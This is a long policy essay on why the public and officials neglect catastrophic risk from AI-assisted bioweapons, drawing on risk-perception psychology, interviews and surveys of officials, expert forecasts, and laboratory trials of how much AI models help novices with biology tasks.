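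The researchers then asked everyone to weigh extinction against healthcare, education and three other current issues, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 0.54 for people who had not considered the city and 0.64 for those who had, a difference that could be due to chance. Making the numbers easier to grasp changed people's stated thresholds but not their priorities, so numbness to large numbers may not be the main reason they don't give extinction a higher priority.

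People also find exponential growth hard to imagine. In 1975, William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people a series of numbers that multiplied at each step and asked them to continue it. In some of the tests, two-thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. An outbreak that begins with 100 cases and doubles every three days would pass 100,000 cases in a month, but someone who saw 100 new cases in the first three days and expected the same increase every three days would predict only 1,100.

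Researchers have replicated this bias in studies of savings and debt, and of COVID-19. In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans underestimated how fast the disease was spreading, and that correcting the mistake increased their support for social distancing. There is no such direct evidence for AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same bias makes forecasts of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, but does not test this. The bias does not obviously extend to AI, because the people in the experiments saw a series of numbers, while a newspaper reader has no single number for what AI can do. Nearly two-thirds of Americans also already say that AI is developing too fast, which would be surprising if the public failed to notice its speed.

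### Is extinction uniquely bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a bigger difference between the first two, but he believed the difference between the last two was bigger, because only extinction would rule out recovery and all the generations that might have followed.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. A large majority ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these people which step was worse, the one from 0% to 80% or the one from 80% to 100%. Other groups answered a changed version of the question. The table shows the share of each group who thought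 the step from 80% to 100% was worse, and so saw extinction as uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

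Schubert and colleagues conclude that Parfit was right about most people, who think first of the immediate deaths and tend to overlook the lost future. The zebra and sterility versions made the deaths less vivid, and more people then saw extinction as uniquely bad, though the increase for the sterility version in the US sample could be due to chance. The main result also held among Oxford students, of whom 37% saw extinction as uniquely bad without a prompt. Among 28 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, 86% did.

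This is one of the better-supported findings here because the researchers repeated it in several samples, but it is easy to overinterpret. The reminder about the long-term future is close to an argument for Parfit's view, so some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The majority isn't necessarily mistaken either, because philosophers disagree about how much the lost future matters.

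The finding also can't explain why people would neglect an engineered pandemic. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and their average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6 out of 7. Someone who thinks the death of 80% of humanity is almost as bad as the death of everyone has good reason to fear a disease that stops short of extinction. The word "extinction" will probably add less than campaigners hope, but that doesn't mean people are indifferent to catastrophe.

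### When dread wins

Slovic's research on perceived risk gives reason to expect people to be very frightened of engineered disease. In a 1987 article in *Science*, he summarised studies in which people had rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new and how controllable they seemed. Two groups of qualities explained much of the variation. Slovic called one "dread", which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic, and the other "unknown risk", which covers those that are new, invisible and slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted governments to regulate it. Two of the lay groups surveyed ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts, who judged mostly by the number of deaths, ranked it 20th. Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated the early ratings almost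 40 years later and found much the same two groups of qualities.

An engineered pandemic would seem to score high on both of Slovic's factors, dread and unfamiliarity. If his account is right, people will fear it more than the statistics warrant, whereas Wiener expects them to fear it less.

Dread clearly drove the public response to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. Sunstein cites reports of frantic calls to paediatricians and a rush for Cipro, an antibiotic that most experts thought unnecessary. He argues that strong emotion can make people ignore probability altogether. One of his sources is a 2001 paper by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1%, and only $10 when it was 99%. This result calls for some caution, because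 a large group of laboratories later repeated a different experiment from the same paper, about kisses and money, and did not find the effect.

People have no event or images to help them picture the danger of AI-enabled biotechnology. In 2001, by contrast, they had a real attack in front of them. Slovic noted that even an accident with few or no deaths can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come, as they did after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Nuclear war has never happened on a large scale, but Trippenbach and colleagues point out that fear of it could draw on pictures of Hiroshima and, for people alive in the 1980s, memories of cities bombed in the Second World War.

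Dread also seems to depend on the question. When a pollster named a biological attack in March 2026, almost as many US voters were extremely concerned about it as about nuclear weapons. Slovic's participants likewise rated hazards from a list, so his method shows how people feel about a danger when prompted, not how often they think about it. Pachur's team found that feelings mattered more when students rated how risky something was than when they estimated how often it killed. The two accounts may therefore be compatible, because people can dread an engineered disease when somebody mentions it and not think about it otherwise. This is an inference, since nobody has measured both reactions to AI-enabled biotechnology in the same people.

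Hearing about a technology's benefits may also weaken dread. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) found in an experiment that people who read about a technology's benefits judged its risks to be lower, and later researchers replicated the result. Most people first hear about AI in biology as a source of medicines, so they may feel less dread than we would expect from Slovic's two groups of qualities, at least until something goes wrong.

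People may also avoid thinking about the danger because it is so frightening. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. However, about 20 laboratories tried and failed to replicate one of the theory's classic experiments.

### Tests that mention AI or engineered disease

Researchers have seldom tested any of these explanations on AI and biology together. The work on COVID-19 was about a disease unrelated to AI, and Schubert's team did not say what caused the catastrophe in their study. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI and found that the extinction message had the least effect, but that result doesn't show which mechanism was responsible.

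Coleman and colleagues came closest when, in two of their experiments, they named advanced AI and an engineered pandemic among the possible causes of extinction, alongside nuclear war and asteroids. In their surveys of extinction in general, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15%. These estimates are hard to explain by the availability heuristic, because people who judged extinction unlikely for lack of a remembered example should have given tiny numbers. The median chance at which respondents would make extinction the highest priority was 30% for Americans and 40% for Chinese respondents. A separate group of Americans ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

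These percentages may not mean much. In another experiment, the same researchers spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the chance of an event by the harm it would do. Afterwards, their median estimate of extinction risk was 5%, compared with 12% among people without the training, which suggests that many had not thought hard about the number before. But once again, people's priorities stayed the same.

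Coleman's team suggests that many people may also rank extinction where they do because they put present suffering first, though the team did not study closely how people weigh those suffering now against the future of humanity. Someone who would rather pay for a hospital this year than reduce a 5% risk over the coming century may have no trouble picturing the danger.

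## How do officials and legislators see it?

Most people in the psychologists' experiments had little reason to think about catastrophe until a researcher asked them to. Officials who govern AI or biotechnology have to think about such risks as part of their jobs. They can ask experts for a briefing, and some can read classified reports. If the danger felt abstract only because people knew too little, these officials should find it easier to act on. The few studies of them suggest that many take the danger seriously but doubt that their own institutions could cope with it.

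### Sixteen interviews

Nathan and Hyams, of the University of Warwick, interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or non-governmental organisations. All had a role in governing AI or biotechnology, though some did not work directly on catastrophic threats.

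The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes. The researchers asked about dangers from technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well existing arrangements deal with them, and what prevents better ones. They labelled the ideas in the transcripts and merged the labels into broader groups. For example, they put "disaster as motivator" under "reactiveness", which they put under "scepticism". The final four themes were scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government.

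The interviewees were sceptical that existing arrangements would work, not that a catastrophe could happen. In early 2020, a UN policy lead on health security said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". An AI policy author was unsure what the response to an international AI crisis would be.

Several interviewees expected reform only after a disaster. In late 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic, an epidemiologist who had advised governments pointed out that the United States changed how it thought about threats only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way.

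The interviewees' explanations for this, grouped under the theme of "realism", were mostly political. One said that any government with something to offer in a crisis, such as a vaccine, must serve its own citizens first. An intergovernmental civil servant said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization respond to instructions from member states, the daily news and agencies competing with them for budgets, so they have little incentive to look at future risks.

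Another interviewee, who had left a government research post for civil society, blamed a lack of time, and compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs who can only think about the next thing. Lawmakers who are short of time might accept a brief argument that comes with a draft clause, but those with no incentive to care will probably ignore even a good argument.

Interviewees also turned quickly from threats to problems they could solve. Early in the COVID-19 crisis, an interviewer asked a British research policy official whether their answer about threats from future technology would have been the same a year earlier. The official said no, and was soon explaining how to run a research programme: keep it small, connect it to central government, avoid red tape and be willing to stop. Nathan and Hyams call this the "problem-solving mindset" and found it mainly among people dealing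 with specific, current problems. The habit suits most government work, but when a threat has no precedent, it probably draws officials' attention to whichever parts resemble something their office already does.

The third theme, "influence", was more hopeful. Interviewees thought individuals could change policy, often through their choice of words. One said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, who would find it "too far out". This interviewee thought "tail end risk mitigation" might fit better with existing policy. Another hoped that in three to five years they could mention such work to a four-star general without seeming like a "doomsday prepper". Officials who privately fear a catastrophe may therefore describe it in terms too bland for others to picture it.

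Legislators can apparently help prevent a catastrophe without understanding the risk themselves, if someone on their staff does. One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to take a certain catastrophic risk seriously. Together they changed a few words in a directive, and a significant sum went to research on the ethics of the subject. The interviewee said the member neither cared about the issue nor understood it.

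The last theme, "governance outside government", covers the interviewees' hopes that scientists would follow codes of conduct and that research funders, companies and investors would use their influence. They had some doubts, and the director of one non-governmental organisation warned that if a single country imposed rules, businesses might move to another. Nathan and Hyams noticed that the interviewees did not mention new bodies such as commissions for future generations. They suggest that other researchers study whether policymakers avoid proposing reforms to their own institutions.

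### Institutions or minds?

Nathan and Hyams sort the obstacles to better policy into three levels. At the societal level, interviewees described economic and strategic competition between states. At the organisational level, they described short-term incentives, the lack of a shared language, difficulty starting reform, and topics that everyone overlooks. They identified no new obstacles at the individual level.

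Nathan and Hyams conclude that officials neglect catastrophic risk partly by accident, because no one is clearly responsible for it and busy people drop it. New procedures could fix this without confronting anyone powerful. But rivalry between states and the pressure of elections also lead officials to neglect the risk, and these would be much harder to change. Nathan and Hyams compare this with climate change, where senior officials have long accepted the science but still do not act decisively.

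On this account, the obstacles come more from institutions than from individual psychology. If so, teaching officials about the availability heuristic or exponential growth would leave most of the problem unsolved.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. People who underestimate rare events believe their estimates are correct, so they can't report that error as easily as a funding rule that gets in their way. Interviews would therefore tend to reveal institutional obstacles even if psychological ones mattered just as much. The finding of no *new* obstacles at the individual level also doesn't rule out the biases that earlier researchers had proposed.

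The sample was small, and the researchers recruited people through trusted contacts and referrals. They do not claim that the results apply to all policymakers. The interviews also took place at least two years before the release of ChatGPT, some of them during a pandemic. The interviews are good evidence that some senior people hold these attitudes, but they don't show how common the attitudes are.

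### National security practitioners in 2026

A newer and larger study, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), surveyed people who work on US national security. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute. It invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Because the researchers recruited through professional networks, people who already considered AI important are probably over-represented, and 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

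Respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. The most common choice was "adversarial misuse", which 72% put in their top three, followed by automated disinformation at 51%. But the survey did not measure concern about biological misuse separately, because the researchers gave both biological and cyber weapons as examples of adversarial misuse. A respondent worried only about hackers would have chosen the same option as one who feared a pandemic. The Bullfinch poll of the public had the same flaw.

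Respondents also divided 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with other technologies, which allows a rough comparison of biology with cybersecurity. Software and cybersecurity received 22 points on average, while biotechnology and the other four each received within two points of an even share (about 17). Respondents may have been thinking about opportunities as well as threats when they divided the points.

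Only 25 respondents, mostly specialists in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, answered an optional section on chemical and biological weapons. They were more worried about biology than chemistry. 64% were very or extremely concerned that AI would make it harder to separate helpful from harmful research in biology, compared with 41% for chemistry. A third thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk that someone would develop a biological weapon, another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years, and 12% thought it was unlikely ever to do so.

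In the same group, 52% thought AI favoured attackers over defenders in chemical and biological weapons, 24% expected a rough balance and 12% thought it favoured defenders. The group was so small that one person's answer can change a figure by about four percentage points.

The specialists also disagreed about what the danger is. Some found AI-designed pathogens alarming in themselves. Others thought the main difficulty was growing, storing and spreading a pathogen, and one called the design work "neat and exciting and scary" but far less important. They were also divided on whether the main threat came from small groups or states.

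All respondents could estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Twenty-six percent put it at 10% or higher, and the Institute for Security and Technology reports that 40% put it at 5% or higher. The question covered any way AI might cause such a catastrophe, so these figures don't show how much of the worry was about disease.

The researchers also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 61% placed the actual risk in the same range as the most they would accept, or in a higher one. This comparison leaves out nearly half of the sample, whose views may differ.

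Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, the think tank's chief executive, argue in the foreword that practitioners have largely reached the right conclusion but their institutions have not acted on it. Nathan and Hyams heard something similar six years earlier. But both studies relied on people already interested in the subject, so neither can show that a typical official accepts the danger.

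Respondents also saw institutional gaps in defenses against AI threats. Asked which gaps were most significant, 59% chose the speed of response, 48% chose laws and regulations, and 38% chose coordination between government and companies. In written comments, several said their colleagues assumed they had more time than they did. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote.

One interviewee hoped to discuss catastrophe with a four-star general, and a retired three-star general has now raised the subject. That suggests it has become more respectable, though a retired officer risks less by raising it than a serving one does. The survey answers were also confidential, so respondents could express fears they might not mention to their superiors.

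### What legislators say in public

None of these studies surveyed legislators or their staff about AI and biology. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 17% of respondents with government experience (about 16 people) had worked in or for Congress, but the report does not give their answers separately. Legislators' public statements may differ from what they believe.

*Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects more than a dozen statements by US politicians from both parties. One calls artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Another calls AI the biggest technological threat since the atomic bomb. Some politicians therefore publicly use the kind of language that an official thought, a few years earlier, would scare senior leaders.

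None of the statements mentions disease or biological weapons. One politician worried about AI in cyber war, nuclear war and "war on the ground", but didn't mention biological war. The book is about superhuman AI escaping human control, and its authors had little reason to collect remarks about anything else, so the omission doesn't show that legislators ignore biology. California's legislators did include AI help with biological weapons among the risks covered by SB 53.

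Legislators may find it easier to picture an AI rebellion than an AI-assisted epidemic. One legislator refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Yong-Bee Lim writes in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists that SkyNet comes up at every meeting about AI. Lim also cites a study that found four prominent stories about AI in government and public discussion: an arms race, killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush. None closely resembles a person using a chatbot to help start an epidemic.

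Lim's paper was for the Federation's round table in June 2025. Staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan attended, as did officials from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Many participants were confident that governments could reduce the risk now, despite uncertainty about when and how it might arise. Several thought that fragmented responsibilities and a lack of people championing the issue had held back progress. The Federation's report does not separate officials' views from those of academics and companies, so readers cannot tell whether the legislative staff were as confident. The Future of Life Institute also funded this event.

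### Why expertise is not enough

To understand the danger, an official has to combine knowledge from different people. In another background paper for the round table, Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists notes that few people can keep up with both AI and biology. According to the Center for a New American Security (2025), a think tank in Washington, a handful of companies have most of the expertise in advanced AI but lack expertise in national security.

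An official who wants to quantify Anterola and colleagues' three factors (attempts, chance of success and harm) would need several kinds of expert. An intelligence analyst may know something about who would try. An AI developer knows what the model can do, but judging whether that would help in a laboratory requires a biologist. An epidemiologist can estimate the harm. Each can reasonably say that the answer depends on the others, so the official may still lack a clear picture after four good briefings. Several respondents to the 2026 survey said that the government lacked the expertise to check what AI companies told it, so the official may even have to take the developer's part on trust.

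It is also unclear which official should attend the briefings. In a third background paper, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute asks whether a government should treat an AI model that can design DNA as a weapon, a software product or a public health issue. In the United States, the defence, health and homeland security departments could each take responsibility for part of the subject or leave it to the others.

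The secrecy that keeps evidence from the public also stops knowledge from spreading inside government. An official with the right clearance can read classified research but cannot describe it to a colleague who lacks it or use the research to defend a budget in public. Even an official who finds the danger concrete may have to speak about it in general terms.

What officials learn can also go out of date quickly. One participant at the round table said that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used AI models from 2022. Stephenson's paper gives an example of rapid change. In early 2024, studies by RAND and the AI company OpenAI found that AI models gave at most a small uplift. By May 2025, Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model, citing its improved knowledge and abilities related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

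Few officials have time to keep studying catastrophic risk from AI-enabled biotechnology. Legislators busy with votes and constituents' complaints will put off work that has no deadline, such as preparing for a pandemic that may never happen. Briefings can teach them about the danger, but they take time from the same crowded schedules. Elections make this worse because voters tend to reward disaster relief more than preparation.

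Staff turnover probably matters too, though neither Nathan and Hyams nor Tkeshelashvili and colleagues measured it. The member of Congress in the interviewee's story relied on one persuaded aide, and if that aide left, the office might lose interest. Respondents to the 2026 survey who had worked for the government had served a median of ten years, but they may still have changed posts often during that time.

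### No budget line for a harm avoided

Preparation is hard to describe in terms a finance ministry can use. The UN health security expert told Nathan and Hyams that budget officials have no standard definition of "preparedness". When a health ministry asks for money for it, treasury officials ask what it means and what return they will get. The epidemiologist added that public health agencies in Britain and the United States struggle to get steady funding, partly because governments treat each emergency as an unpredictable exception.

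Suppose the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is 1.5%, and a programme costing $1 billion a year would halve it. If an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, the programme would save $7.5 billion a year on average, far more than it costs. But the chance of ten years without an epidemic is 86% without the programme (0.985¹⁰) and 93% with it (0.9925¹⁰). After a decade, a treasury official will probably see $10 billion of spending and no epidemic, and will have no way to tell whether the money made a difference.

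Officials can see the failures of a biodetection programme much more easily than its successes. BioWatch, a US system meant to detect the release of biological agents in cities, often raised false alarms in response to naturally occurring microbes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these errors undermined trust in the system. Officials could count the false alarms, but they would have no record of an attack that somebody abandoned for fear of detection.

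Officials may therefore find it easier to fund work that produces results even when nobody attacks. The 25 specialists who answered Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' questions on chemical and biological weapons also chose the use of AI they thought would do most to reduce the threat. The most popular choice was watching for pathogens and giving early warning, at 36%, while checking orders for synthetic DNA and speeding up medical treatments received 20% each. A system that watches for pathogens can also detect natural outbreaks, so its managers could show the treasury results in a year without an attack.

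## Is it a mistake to wait for clearer evidence?

A treasury official who refuses to pay for protection against an AI-assisted pandemic may be making a sensible choice. Nobody has ever caused one, the money could go to hospitals, and next year's evidence may be better. His doubt is a misperception only if the evidence clearly contradicts it, and specialists disagree about whether it does. The Irish Times's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which develops tests of AI models, said he anticipated a major disruption within a year, potentially a large bioweapon incident. The same month, the Stanford biologist Drew Endy judged that chatbots had so far had a fairly limited effect on the risk. enikos.gr's *New York Times* (2026), a Greek summary of the newspaper's analysis, reports his view and adds that models trained on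 biological data could change that.

### What experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. COVID-19 killed about 150 times that number in its first two years.

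The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if, by early 2026, AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving problems with laboratory experiments. A forecaster who gave both answers must have thought this unlikely to happen so soon. If q is the chance that AI reaches that level in time, the overall risk is at least q × 1.5%, so it can be 0.3% only if q is 20% or less. (Medians of a group need not obey this rule exactly.)

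By April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team, which most participants had expected to happen only after 2030. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, o3 also beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a different panel of 77 people a similar question after o3's success. The panel's median estimate of the yearly risk was still 0.3%, not 1.5%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

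Perhaps these people were less worried from the start. They may also have given AI companies credit for new safeguards. The experts in the earlier survey thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, the risk would be 1.25%, but that protections on AI models and compulsory checks on synthetic DNA orders would reduce it to 0.4%. Or perhaps a test that seemed alarming in advance seemed less so once a model had passed it. The two surveys can't separate these explanations, and the 1.5% is best read as a guess about a situation people had not yet seen.

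### A trial with 153 beginners

In 2023, Sandbrink called for studies of how much AI helps people compared with the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

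For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, which was completed by four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success. People with AI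 also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial was easier than a real attack in that the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and let participants do the tasks separately, so nobody had to find materials or combine the steps into one project. It was harder in that participants could study only during the sessions. Many also used AI poorly; 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

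Before anyone knew the results, Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict how many people in each group would complete the core sequence.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, though there were too few of them to rule out chance. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of an outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

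Experts underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. Because they have erred in both directions, legislators have some reason to distrust their estimates, but no reason to assume that the true risk is lower.

AI helped far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours to solve the longest. With AI models from about the same period as Hong's, beginners were 4.16 times as accurate as without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, beginners with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The study was small, and only ten people did the written and multiple-choice questions. Its results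 and Hong's could easily both be right, because a person can find the correct answer and then fail to put it into practice.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 AI models. The closest recent study tested planning rather than laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with little or no training in the relevant science to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased AI model, and others used only public tools such as internet search. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. By the researchers' criteria, the model gave a confirmed, meaningful advantage only for radiological weapons. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, which develops AI models, so an outside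 team should repeat the test.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

Sceptics say Hong's beginners failed even with AI's help because they lacked tacit knowledge. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already argued that chatbots did not meaningfully raise the risk beyond what the internet allowed. Information alone does not cause harm, because someone must still physically make and release something.

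In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons but achieved far less than its spending would suggest. Much of the necessary skill belonged to teams rather than individuals, and secrecy and bad management kept people from sharing it. The Soviet difficulties and Aum Shinrikyo's failure suggest that a beginner with a chatbot would have little chance, though the comparison isn't exact. A state planning for war wants large and reliable supplies, whereas a person who wants to start an epidemic may need to succeed only once.

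In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reply that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they treat the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also examine past efforts to document virus production, and argue that language models can put the important parts of such work into words. They report that three models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance for producing a live virus.

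Their conclusion that AI can already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon goes further than their evidence. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can master difficult practical work, but that work involved explosives rather than living organisms, and people who tried and failed rarely become case studies. Two specialists recognised good advice in a conversation, but this doesn't show that a beginner could follow it. Nearly all of Hong's participants failed, even with newer models.

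Some of the skills in question may be easier to learn than the sceptics suggest. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish routine laboratory technique, which they say a beginner can learn alone in weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. Hong's trial gives this view some support. The researchers had expected people without a teacher to struggle to keep cells alive, but 55% of the internet group and 69% of the AI group managed it, though almost no one completed the longer sequence.

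If those failures happened because people lacked hands-on skill, a better chatbot would help only a little, but if the chatbot misled them, the next model might help a lot. To find out which it was, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations. They looked at one task that began with a choice people could make entirely on a computer.

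According to the original records, 56 people in the AI group asked for the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task. Many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and used them, so a lack of practical skill explains fewer of the failures than it first seemed to. Only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate among those with a workable plan was therefore 12 in 29 (41%), not 12 in 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues say that the AI models of 2025 often gave wrong advice at this stage and that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes.

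The 41% success rate is probably too high for beginners in general, because the participants who spotted bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 17 still failed, so a lack of practical skill remains a barrier. But sceptics can't use Hong's trial to show that this barrier will remain as models improve, because much of what the trial measured was the quality of the advice in 2025.

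### Is the lone attacker a distraction?

Critics also complain that the debate concentrates on a lone beginner starting a pandemic, which draws attention away from likelier threats. States are one such threat, and enikos.gr reports that Anthropic had received pathogen-related requests that seemed to come from foreign state laboratories. Terrorists may prefer simpler weapons, such as the nerve gas Aum Shinrikyo used to kill 13 people in Tokyo in 1995. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram, a West African militant group, had used chatbots for help with explosives.

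The complaint is fair insofar as tests on beginners reveal little about how much AI helps experts. But a less likely threat can do more expected harm than a likelier one. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the danger from lone attackers by multiplying the number of people able to make a virus by the chances that one of them would try, avoid arrest and start an epidemic. He estimated that if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which is more than most conventional terrorist campaigns kill.

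The estimate is very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the median estimate from his 11 reviewers was 0.6%. He also says that attacks by states, and attacks with agents that don't spread between people, need separate analyses. Even past forecasts of this kind are hard to judge as right or wrong. In a 2005 survey that he cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2007, but whether those count depends on how small an attack can be and still qualify.

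Nobody in this dispute has shown that money for one threat came out of the budget for another. Some measures also work against several threats. A company that checks who is ordering synthetic DNA might stop a lone beginner or a terrorist group, though probably not a state that can make its own.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that would remain even if everyone argued in good faith. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries, jobs and habits have come to depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the cars' most serious problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

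AI-enabled biotechnology fits this pattern, and it can be harder to reverse. A city can restrict cars after a century of driving, although with great difficulty, but nobody can recall the copies of an AI model once its developer has published the file. Clear evidence about a model may also arrive after the model is out of date. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, the results came out the following February, and the analysis of the bad advice came out nine months later. By then, people had been using newer models for most of a year.

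Collingridge's point was that acting early and waiting both have drawbacks, though the dilemma is sometimes quoted as an argument for acting early. Someone who acts early knows little about the technology's effects, and may control a minor problem while missing more serious ones. A rule about chatbots written in 2023, for example, might have done nothing about biological design tools. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, actively looking for signs of error, and keeping alternatives open. This advice favours delaying a model's publication over permanently banning it, and a screening rule with a review date over one without. It also favours deciding in advance which test result will trigger which safeguard.

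### A break-even calculation

People who disagree about the size of a risk can still ask how large it would have to be to justify a particular safeguard. If the safeguard costs C a year and removes a fraction f of the risk of a loss L, it pays for itself when the yearly risk is higher than:

C ÷ (f × L)

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and removes a fifth of the risk of a $1 trillion loss. It is worth buying if the annual chance of that loss is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is $100 million divided by $200 billion (a fifth of $1 trillion). An official therefore doesn't have to decide whether the true risk is 0.2% or 1.5% a year, because both are above that threshold.

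The method leaves some disagreement. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. At 0.005%, the $100 million safeguard would prevent an average of $10 million of losses a year, and at 1% it would prevent $2 billion. The survey question also covered accidents and outbreaks that didn't involve AI, which a safeguard on AI models wouldn't affect.

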